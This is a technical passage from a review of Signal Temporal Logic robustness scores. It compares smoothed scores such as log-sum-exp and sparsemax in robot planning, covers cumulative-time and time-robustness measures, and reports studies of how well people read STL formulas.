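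The second guarantee concerns the gradient. Suppose n violating samples lie at least Δ beyond all the others. Their combined sparsemax weight is then at least nΔ/γ, or 1 if that number exceeds 1, regardless of how many other samples there are. For log-sum-exp, if N other samples all lie exactly Δ away and the violating samples are equal, the combined weight is

n / (n + N·e^(−kΔ)).

To keep the worst-case error at a fixed value ε, k must equal log(m)/ε. With this k, if the gap Δ is smaller than ε, the weight on the violation falls towards zero as the task gets longer.

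### A robot arm that waits beside a person

Damera and colleagues tested both guarantees on a simulated seven-joint robot arm that hands a part to a person. The arm must stay out of a zone reserved for the person's reach until it has picked up the part. In the test, it overshoots 1 cm into the zone for about 0.3 seconds, a violation of 18 or 19 samples, then waits just outside until the pickup. When the horizon grows from 10 to 80 seconds, the harmless wait grows from 287 to 3,787 samples.

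The exact score of this behaviour is −0.05. The smoothed scores all have the same worst-case error of 0.2 per operator. The last two columns show medians over 16 pickup and handover locations from a separate experiment, in which a planner started from a similar overshoot and adjusted the arm's torques over a 40-second horizon.

| Score | Value (exact: −0.05) | Weight on the violation, 10 s | Weight on the violation, 80 s | First update that satisfies the formula | Exact score after 100 updates |
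|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log-sum-exp | +0.023 | 0.216 | 0.036 | 6 | 0.001 |
| sound log-sum-exp | −0.177 | 0.216 | 0.036 | 17 | 0.097 |
| generalized mean, p = 0 and q = 1 | −0.0006 | 0.024 | 0.0024 | 5 | 0.003 |
| generalized mean, p = −10 and q = 10 | −0.029 | 0.588 | 0.467 | 1 | 0.014 |
| sparsemax | −0.220 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.172 |

At 80 seconds, less than 4% of the log-sum-exp gradient comes from the intrusion, compared with all of the sparsemax gradient. The same effect appears in the gradient with respect to the torques, where the part that comes from the violation falls by a factor of 5.4 under log-sum-exp and stays the same under sparsemax.

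A low weight didn't always make the planner slow, though. The generalized mean with q = 1 has the lowest weights in the table, yet it satisfied the formula in 15 of the 16 locations, typically after 5 updates. A violated average produces a short gradient, but the planner used only the gradient's direction. That direction comes from the violating samples, whereas most of the log-sum-exp gradient comes from the wait. The average would probably do worse with a solver that uses the gradient's length.

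Log-sum-exp scored the initial violation as a success, so the planner's early updates only reduced effort, and the improvement was a by-product. When the planner started from a deeper overshoot of 2 cm, its worst result after 100 updates was 3 cm inside the zone.

The test favours sparsemax in one respect. The worst-case error of 0.2 corresponds to 4 cm, but the gap between the intrusion and the waiting position was only 1.5 cm. With an error of 1 cm, log-sum-exp would have put more than 98% of its weight on the violation even at 80 seconds, by the formula above. Damera and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller error restores this weight, but say that nobody knows the gap when choosing the error. A smaller error also makes the gradient change more abruptly.

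### What sparsemax costs

Sparsemax rejects some valid plans because it gives a negative score to a plan that stays out of the zone by less than sparsemax's error. In a tight space there may be no other plan. When many samples are tied, this error is larger than that of the sound log-sum-exp. In the test with the arm, it was 0.17 (3.4 cm) for sparsemax and 0.13 (2.5 cm) for the sound log-sum-exp. In the torque experiment with a 40-second horizon, 3 of 32 sparsemax runs never met the planner's own constraint, although the median run satisfied the exact formula after one or two updates. Measured by their own constraints, the two sound scores were also closer in speed, with medians of 10 to 20 updates for sparsemax and 12.5 to 29 for the sound log-sum-exp.

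The zeros also prevent a sample just beyond the threshold from influencing the gradient, so the gradient gives no indication that the optimizer's next step may turn that sample into a violation. In a nested formula, a zero at an inner operator keeps information about the sample from reaching any operator above it.

Sparsemax also does little to break the ties between weak and strong behaviours. For "eventually", a second step at the same height raises the score by γ/4, and all the extra steps together can add no more than γ/2. With the wheeled robot's settings, this limit is about 10 cm. Positions well outside the target get no gradient, so the score does not push the optimizer to bring them in. Sparsemax deliberately keeps the locality of the standard score and shares the weight only among samples that are nearly tied.

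That locality makes the calculations faster. Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation*, skip the derivatives that sparsemax sets to zero. They planned for two robot arms that share a hand-off zone, where each arm must stay out of a cell until the other has left it. Starting from the previous plan, their solver took 0.12 to 0.40 seconds, which was 6.4 to 27 times faster than a standard solver with the sound log-sum-exp. Part of this gain comes from other differences between the programs, but with the same solver, skipping the zero derivatives still made the calculation 3.9 to 7.0 times faster.

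A planner can also avoid smoothing errors altogether by using Han and colleagues' exact reformulation, which Damera and colleagues summarize. To ensure that a minimum is at least 0, the planner requires every part to be at least 0. To ensure that a maximum is at least 0, it requires some weighted average of the parts to be at least 0 and lets the solver choose the weights. The reformulation permits exactly the same trajectories as the original constraint but needs extra variables. It removes the trade-off between accuracy and smoothness, but trajectories that tie under the standard score still tie.

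### How the scores compare

The third column is the largest possible difference from the exact minimum or maximum at a single operator with m values.

| Score | What the sign proves | Largest error | Samples that influence the gradient | Effect of a longer visit under "eventually" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| standard | satisfaction or violation | none | one, apart from ties | none |
| log-sum-exp | nothing near zero | log(m)/k, in either direction | all, mostly those near the extreme | small bonus |
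| sound log-sum-exp | satisfaction, if positive | log(m)/k, always too low | all, mostly those near the extreme | small bonus |
| Gilpin and colleagues | satisfaction, if positive | log(m)/k for the minimum; depends on the margins for the maximum | all, mostly those near the extreme | almost none |
| AGM and generalized mean | satisfaction or violation | depends on the margins | many; only the violating ones in a violated "always" | large bonus, smaller at high q |
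| sparsemax | satisfaction, if positive | γ/2, always too low | only those near the extreme | small bonus |

None of the formulas in the table takes account of when a success happens, because none depends on the order of its terms. A signal that succeeds once at the start of the window gets the same score as one that succeeds once at the deadline. Mehdipour and colleagues interpret a high AGM score for "eventually" as satisfying the requirement early and for a long time, but an early arrival raises the score only if the system then stays. The smooth average of Uzun and colleagues allows a separate weight for each sample, so an engineer could make early successes count for more, but would have to choose those weights by hand.

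## Is the score wrong, or is the requirement incomplete?

A robot that must "eventually" be at a charging station can drive straight through the middle of it and score as high as one that stops there to charge. The fault could lie with the score, or with the engineer for writing "eventually" when they meant "long enough to charge".

The score can be defended because it is meant to measure tolerance to the worst case. *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using Multi-Objective Reasoning* (Schön and Lindemann, 2026) defines robustness against every error up to a given size, so the errors can all push in the same direction at once. A robot that spends four samples 1 metre inside a region is no safer against such errors than one that spends a single sample there, because an error slightly above 1 metre can push all four samples out. Both robots score 1, which is correct as a measure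 of the worst case.

For collision avoidance, the worst instant may be all that matters, because two aircraft need to be in the same place only once to collide. If they pass 50 metres apart but are kilometres apart for the rest of the flight, an average over the whole flight would hide the danger. Schön and Lindemann propose a richer measure, but they acknowledge that the standard one is widely used in safety analysis and in the design of robust systems. The standard measure also requires very little information. An engineer who knows that a position error never exceeds 10 metres can rely on any score above 10 without knowing how often errors occur or whether they are related.

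On this view, the formula for the robot at the charging station is at fault, because "eventually" means that one moment is enough. That seems right for the robot, but equal scores can also mislead when the formula matches exactly what the engineer meant.

### Equal guarantees, unequal chances of failure

Suppose each sample's margin has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, and the score is also 0.1. A margin of 0.1 drops below zero if its error is more than one standard deviation below the mean, which has a probability of 0.159. The table assumes that all other samples are too far from the limit to affect the outcome. The last column instead assumes a single error that shifts every sample by the same amount.

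| Requirement | Samples with a margin of 0.1 | Chance of failure, independent errors | Chance of failure, one shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventually | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| eventually | 4 | 0.0006 | 0.16 |
| always | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| always | 5 | 0.58 | 0.16 |

"Eventually" fails only if all the qualifying samples drop below zero, so with four of them the probability of failure is 0.159⁴, or 0.0006. "Always" fails if any sample drops below zero, so with five tight samples the probability is 1 − 0.841⁵, or 0.58. All four signals have the same worst-case guarantee, but their chances of failure differ by up to a factor of about 900.

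A higher score can go with a higher chance of failure. Suppose a signal must always stay above a limit, and each sample is subject to independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A signal with ten samples, each 0.15 above the limit, scores 0.15 and fails about half the time. A signal with one sample 0.1 above the limit and the rest far above it scores 0.1 but fails only about 16% of the time.

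The number of tight samples stops mattering once the score is much larger than the typical error. At a score of 0.5, or five standard deviations, a single tight sample fails about 3 times in 10 million, and at least one of 1,000 tight samples fails only about 3 times in 10,000. But planners that minimize effort tend not to leave that much margin, as with the least-effort plans that reached their limit only at the deadline.

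No change to the formula would remove these differences. "Always above the limit" may fully state what the engineer wants, but the score lacks information about the errors. An engineer who has it can estimate the chance of failure directly, for example by simulating the plan many times with noise.

### Five intentions that a formula can omit

The charging robot is a different case because the formula itself is too weak. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements match what people want. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) point out in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* that a single behaviour that meets a formula but violates the intent shows that the formula is invalid. Each row of the table contains such a behaviour.

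| Intention | Usual formula | Behaviour that meets it against the intent | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay a while | eventually, within 60 s, at the station | the robot crosses the station without stopping | eventually, within 60 s, always for 10 s, at the station |
| respond promptly | after heavy braking, the airbag operates within 10 ms | it takes 9.99 ms every time | an averaged "eventually", or time robustness as a second measure |
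| limit total exposure | always, voltage at most 2.0 times its nominal peak | the voltage stays at 1.9 for a whole minute | a limit on the total time above 1.7 |
| exercise the condition | always, if the engine is above 4,000 rpm, then speed is above 20 | a parked car idles | accept a test run only if the engine exceeds 4,000 rpm at some point |
| fail mildly rather than badly | always at most 0.5 m outside the lane | the car drives 0.4 m over the line for the whole trip | add: always, eventually within 5 s, inside the lane |

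The engineer can exclude the idling car by keeping only test runs that satisfy "eventually, engine above 4,000 rpm". If the engineer added this condition to the requirement itself, a gentle drive would count as a violation, and a falsifier would report the parked car as a counterexample. The filter removes vacuous runs, but it still accepts a run in which the engine reaches 4,001 rpm for a single sample.

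The last row concerns a car that sometimes has to leave its lane, for instance to pass a broken-down vehicle. An engineer who expects this may relax the limit, but the relaxed limit then applies at all times. The added formula forbids the car from staying outside the lane for more than 5 seconds at a time. The car could still stay outside for 4.9 seconds, return briefly and leave again, so preventing this also requires a limit on the total time outside.

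Prompt response is harder to put into a formula. Shortening the deadline from 10 milliseconds to 5 would reject the slow airbag, but an airbag that takes 4.99 milliseconds would then tie with one that takes 1. "The sooner the better" is a preference with no threshold, so a score can express it but a yes-or-no formula can't. Leaving out a condition such as "stay for at least 10 seconds" makes the requirement incomplete, but when the score doesn't reflect "the sooner the better", the score is partly at fault.

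### Five signals under five measures

The next table shows the effects of several repairs. The original requirement is that a condition hold at some step from 1 to 10. Each signal has a margin of 2 at the steps listed in the first column and −3 at all others. The last column gives the largest number of steps by which the signal can be delayed and still meet the original requirement.

| Steps at which the condition holds | Eventually | Three steps in a row | Three steps in total | Averaged "eventually" | Delay tolerated |
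|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −3 | −3 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | −3 | −3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2 | −3 | 2 | 1.8 | 8 |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 3 |

Every repair breaks some of the ties in the second column, but each leaves others in place.

### Requiring an unbroken stay

The formula "eventually, always for d seconds" rejects both single-step visits in the table. The early and late stays still tie. A stay of three steps and one of nine would also tie, because staying longer than the formula requires does not raise the score. A single interruption, however brief, is enough to violate the formula.

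The score of the repaired formula is the lowest margin in the best stay, so it has the weaknesses of "always".

Requiring a longer stay than the task needs can still protect against noise. With the independent errors from before, a plan with three consecutive margins of 0.1 fails the three-step requirement 40% of the time. But it fails the weaker requirement, to be there once, only 0.4% of the time, compared with 16% for a plan with a single such margin. Requiring a stay can therefore give a planner with no probability model some of the benefit of one, though the plan takes extra effort.

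### Counting total time

Some requirements limit the total time a system spends in a bad state, whether or not that time is continuous. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an operator for such requirements and motivates it with two examples. The first is IEEE 1547-2018, a standard for connecting local power sources such as solar panels to the grid. Under the standard, a source may never push the voltage above 2.0 times its nominal peak. In any one-minute window, the voltage may exceed 1.7 times the peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in total, 1.4 times for at most 3 milliseconds, and 1.3 times for at most 16 milliseconds. The second example is an artificial pancreas, where episodes of low blood sugar may each be short enough to be harmless but happen too often.

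The new operator, C, requires a condition to hold for at least a given total time within a window. To limit exposure, an engineer applies C to the opposite condition. For example, a one-minute window sampled every 0.1 milliseconds contains about 600,000 samples, so "above 1.7 for at most 16 samples" becomes "below 1.7 for at least 600,000 − 16 samples".

The score for "at least n samples" is the nth largest margin in the window. In an example from the paper, x must exceed 1 at four or more of seven steps, and its margins are 1, 2, 3, 6, 9, −1 and 4. The score is the fourth largest margin, 3, although the paper prints 4, which is the third largest. If every margin changes by less than 3, the four largest stay positive and the signal still meets the requirement. Chen and colleagues prove that this kind of guarantee holds for every formula in the extended logic. They also extend the online monitoring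 intervals of Deshmukh and colleagues to cover the new operator.

The claim that ordinary STL can't express total time is too strong for sampled signals, since one can list every possible set of qualifying samples and join the sets with "or". Requiring four samples out of seven gives 35 sets. The standard score of that long formula is again the fourth largest margin, because each set scores its lowest margin and "or" takes the highest of those scores. The method is useless in practice, as ten samples out of 100 already give about 17 trillion sets. But it explains why the new operator's score, like those of the old ones, is still the margin at a single instant. If the requirement is n samples, that is the nth best instant rather than the best or the worst.

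The new operator masks in a similar way. For the voltage limit of 1.7, the 17th-highest sample in a minute decides the score, and the 16 highest don't affect it. On this part of the requirement, 16 samples at 1.71 therefore count the same as 16 at 1.99. The score is −0.1 whether 17 samples reach 1.8 or the voltage stays at 1.8 for the whole minute. The order of the samples doesn't matter either, so in the table of five signals, the unbroken stay, the scattered visits and the late stay all score 2 in the "three steps in total" column.

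Whether scattered time should count depends on the purpose. Chen and colleagues describe a battery that absorbs surplus solar power until the voltage has settled. In their formula, the voltage has settled if it is below 1.1 times its nominal value for a total of at least 50 minutes in the following hour. If the requirement were "always for 50 minutes", one spike in the middle of the hour would violate it. For a robot that has to charge, however, ten separate seconds at the station may be less useful than ten in a row.

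### Giving credit for speed

Akazaki and Hasuo wanted a score that reflects "as soon as possible". Their averaged version of "eventually" takes the best margin reached so far at each moment of the window, counts it as 0 if it is negative, and averages these values over the window. In a 10-millisecond window, an airbag whose margin jumps from −1 to 1 after 1 millisecond scores 0.9, because its best margin is 1 for the remaining 9 milliseconds. One that operates after 9.99 milliseconds scores 0.001.

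They combine averaged and ordinary operators to express other preferences:

- For a deadline with an extension, the airbag gets full credit up to 5 milliseconds and falling credit from 5 to 10. If it operates after 8, it scores 0.4.
- For "at least 50 milliseconds in first gear, and preferably up to 10 more", a shift after 51 milliseconds scores 0.1 and a shift after 60 scores 1.

The first of these formulas also accounts for one kind of mild failure, since being slightly late now scores higher than being very late. In the second, credit stops increasing at 60 milliseconds, so staying in gear for a full second earns nothing extra.

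Akazaki and Hasuo average the positive and negative margins separately so that violations don't cancel successes. If the average of the positive margins is above zero, the signal must meet the original requirement.

The averaged "eventually" depends on the best margin so far, so it never falls after a success. In the table, the signal that touches its target once at step 2 scores 1.8, the same as the one that stays for four steps. The score therefore reflects how early a signal reaches its target but not how long it stays there. It also trades time against margin, so reaching a margin of 2 halfway through the window scores the same as having a margin of 1 from the start.

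The extra information helped a great deal in searches for failures. Akazaki and Hasuo compared searches guided by the original formula with searches guided by an averaged one, using the simulated car with automatic transmission. The table shows how many searches found the behaviour.

| Behaviour sought | Original formula | Averaged formula |
|---|---|---|
| engine below 2,000 rpm for 40 s | 32 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
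| engine between 3,500 and 4,500 rpm for 10 s in a row | 45 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| fourth gear within 4 s | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| never 1 s in a row in third gear | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The third row shows why. A gear is either engaged or not, so every run that fails to reach fourth gear in 4 seconds has the same standard score. The averaged formula covers the run up to second 10, and a run that reaches fourth gear at second 6 scores lower than one that reaches it at second 9. The optimizer can therefore move towards earlier shifts. The difference was smaller on easier versions of these problems. With 20 seconds instead of 40 in the first row, both formulas succeeded in all 100 searches.

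These results are about searching, and they don't establish that the average reflects how much an engineer values speed. An airbag that deploys twice as fast may be far more than twice as good, or no better if the slower one is already fast enough.

### Measuring delay separately

Rodionova, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications*, distinguish two versions of time robustness, Donzé and Maler's measure of tolerance to timing errors. The synchronous version measures how far the whole formula's truth value can shift in time before the verdict changes. The last column of the table of five signals contains this number for delays. The asynchronous version, a slight modification of Donzé and Maler's recursion, allows predicates to shift by different amounts, as when each robot in a team is late by a different time.

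The two versions hide different information. The synchronous measure gives a tolerated delay of 8 steps both to a signal that meets the condition only at step 2 and to one that meets it from step 2 to step 5, so it doesn't show how long a signal stays. Donzé and Maler's recursion gives the five signals 0, 0, 3, 0 and 3, because the predicate has been true for 3 steps by the end of each four-step stay and for 0 at any isolated visit. It therefore distinguishes stays from isolated visits but, unlike the synchronous measure, gives the visit at step 2 and the visit at the deadline the same score.

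The zero for the visit at step 2 is too low, because the signal still satisfies the requirement after a delay of 8 steps. Rodionova and colleagues prove that the asynchronous value is never larger in magnitude than the synchronous one. They also design controllers that maximize either value, and find that the synchronous one takes less computation because it needs less work for each predicate.

In *Time Robustness for Point-Based Semantics of Metric Interval Temporal Logic*, Silvetti, Compagnucci and colleagues define a similar measure for event logs, such as a bank's record of loan requests and offers. Suppose a response must come between 10 and 20 time units after each request, because an early response is also harmful. The timing margin is the distance to the nearer end of that interval, so responses after 11, 17 and 15 units all meet the requirement, with margins of 1, 3 and 5. But the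 score for a log with many requests is again the minimum margin, so it doesn't show how many responses have a narrow margin.

### Errors in value and time together

Measuring the speed margin and the delay tolerance separately can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a car must reach 80 km/h within 10 seconds. It passes 80 at second 5, gains 5 km/h every second, and reaches 105 at second 10. Its standard score is 25, and it tolerates a delay of 5 seconds. But if it starts 3 seconds late and is also 15 km/h slower than planned, it reaches only 75 and fails the requirement, even though each error is within its own limit.

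Schön and Lindemann therefore define *spatiotemporal robustness* as a set of pairs. Each pair consists of an error in value and a shift in time that the signal can withstand together, and neither number can grow unless the other shrinks. If this car doesn't slow down after second 10, its pairs include (25, 0), (15, 2), (10, 3) and (0, 5). Combining the separate scores would give (25, 5), which is far outside the set.

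The running example is a simulated F-16 that must avoid a no-fly zone, leave a collision corridor by a given time and climb above 1,800 feet during a given period. The measure lets the jet's east, north and altitude readings shift separately, since one sensor may lag behind another.

Checking every combination of errors takes too much computation for most formulas, so Schön and Lindemann also provide a recursion that replaces the minimum and maximum of numbers with the minimum and maximum of sets. This recursion never overstates the errors a signal can tolerate, but like the recursion for time robustness, it can understate them. For example, a signal might have a margin of 2 at step 5 of the ten-step window and −3 at every other step. By the exact definition, it can tolerate an error of nearly 2 in value together with a shift of 4 steps in either direction. The recursion gives a tolerance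 of zero steps, because no single step keeps a positive margin when the signal shifts. It gives the same result for a visit at step 10, which in fact can't tolerate a delay.

The exact definition, by contrast, shows that the visit at step 5 is well placed, but its value barely rises if the signal stays longer. If the signal met the condition from step 4 to step 6, the tolerated shift would only rise from 4 to 5. Both definitions measure the worst case, so neither reflects that three chances are better than one when errors are independent.

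A set of pairs is also harder to use than a single number. If one plan tolerates larger errors in value and another tolerates longer delays, neither is better. An optimizer can't choose between them until somebody decides how many metres of error tolerance are equivalent to one second of delay tolerance.

### Can people see what a formula omits?

All of these repairs depend on someone noticing the omission. In a report on a seminar about formal specifications, Chechik, Kang and colleagues write that researchers understand little about how to check whether a specification reflects a user's intent. Experiments suggest that people can't reliably check this by reading the formula.

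Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, tested 62 people, some with training in formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions from a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a set of STL constraints on the blue team. They had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win, some plans that met them would lose, or no plan could meet them. On average, participants answered 45% correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would give 33%.

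Participants were right more often than not when the constraints guaranteed a win, but wrong more often than not when the constraints allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An engineer makes the same error by picturing a robot that stops at the station, seeing that it meets the requirement, and leaving "stay a while" out of the formula.

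Neither translating the symbols into English nor showing the constraints as a decision tree significantly improved accuracy. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods gave somewhat better answers, but they were equally confident when they were right and when they were wrong. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied students and researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of STL without numerical time limits. According to Siu and colleagues, these participants also misread "eventually" and "until", and they had more trouble turning English into formulas than the reverse.

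Hurley and colleagues ran a follow-up study with 55 people and a simpler game, in which an agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming too close to an opponent. There were only two possible answers, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Before answering, some participants had to draw either one path that met the formula but lost the game, or three that met it and won. This was meant to make them explore what the formula allows.

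| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| read the formula only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| also drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| drew paths and learned whether each one met the formula | 67% | 40 minutes |

Accuracy averaged 65% across all groups, with a standard deviation of 15 points. It did not differ by a statistically significant amount between groups, although drawing paths took nearly twice as long. In the group without feedback, 34% of the paths didn't satisfy the formula.

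Both studies used abstract games and mostly untrained participants, so an engineer who knows a system well may do better. But the games defined winning clearly and simply. Real intentions are often vaguer, which should make the task harder. One participant in the second study described a promising approach, which was to imagine a robot trying to get caught and check whether the formula would stop it.

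A program could help find omitted intentions. Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people varied trajectories that barely satisfy the formula, chosen for their low robustness. These would expose weaknesses in value, such as a robot that only clips the edge of its charging station. But a search for low scores would miss the robot that races through the middle, which has a high score, and the idling car, which has one of the highest. The program would also have to look for extremes in other measures, such as the shortest stay or the latest response, and for runs that never trigger the condition.

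Another approach is to ask the engineer more questions at the start. *ClarifySTL*, a tool built by Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), uses language models to check a written requirement for ambiguous wording and missing times, numbers or conditions before translating it into STL. In an evaluation with people, it clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements. But "Reach the charging station within 60 seconds" has a number, a time and only one meaning, so nothing in it would prompt such a tool to ask how long the robot should stay.

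The paper's own example shows that a clear requirement can still be given the wrong formula. After two questions, the requirement is that if x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, then x₂ decreases by 0.5 for 30 seconds, starting when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The printed formula instead requires x₂ to be below 0.5 during the first 30 seconds of the run. The error may be in the paper rather than the tool, but a signal could satisfy that formula with a high score without ever doing what the requirement describes.
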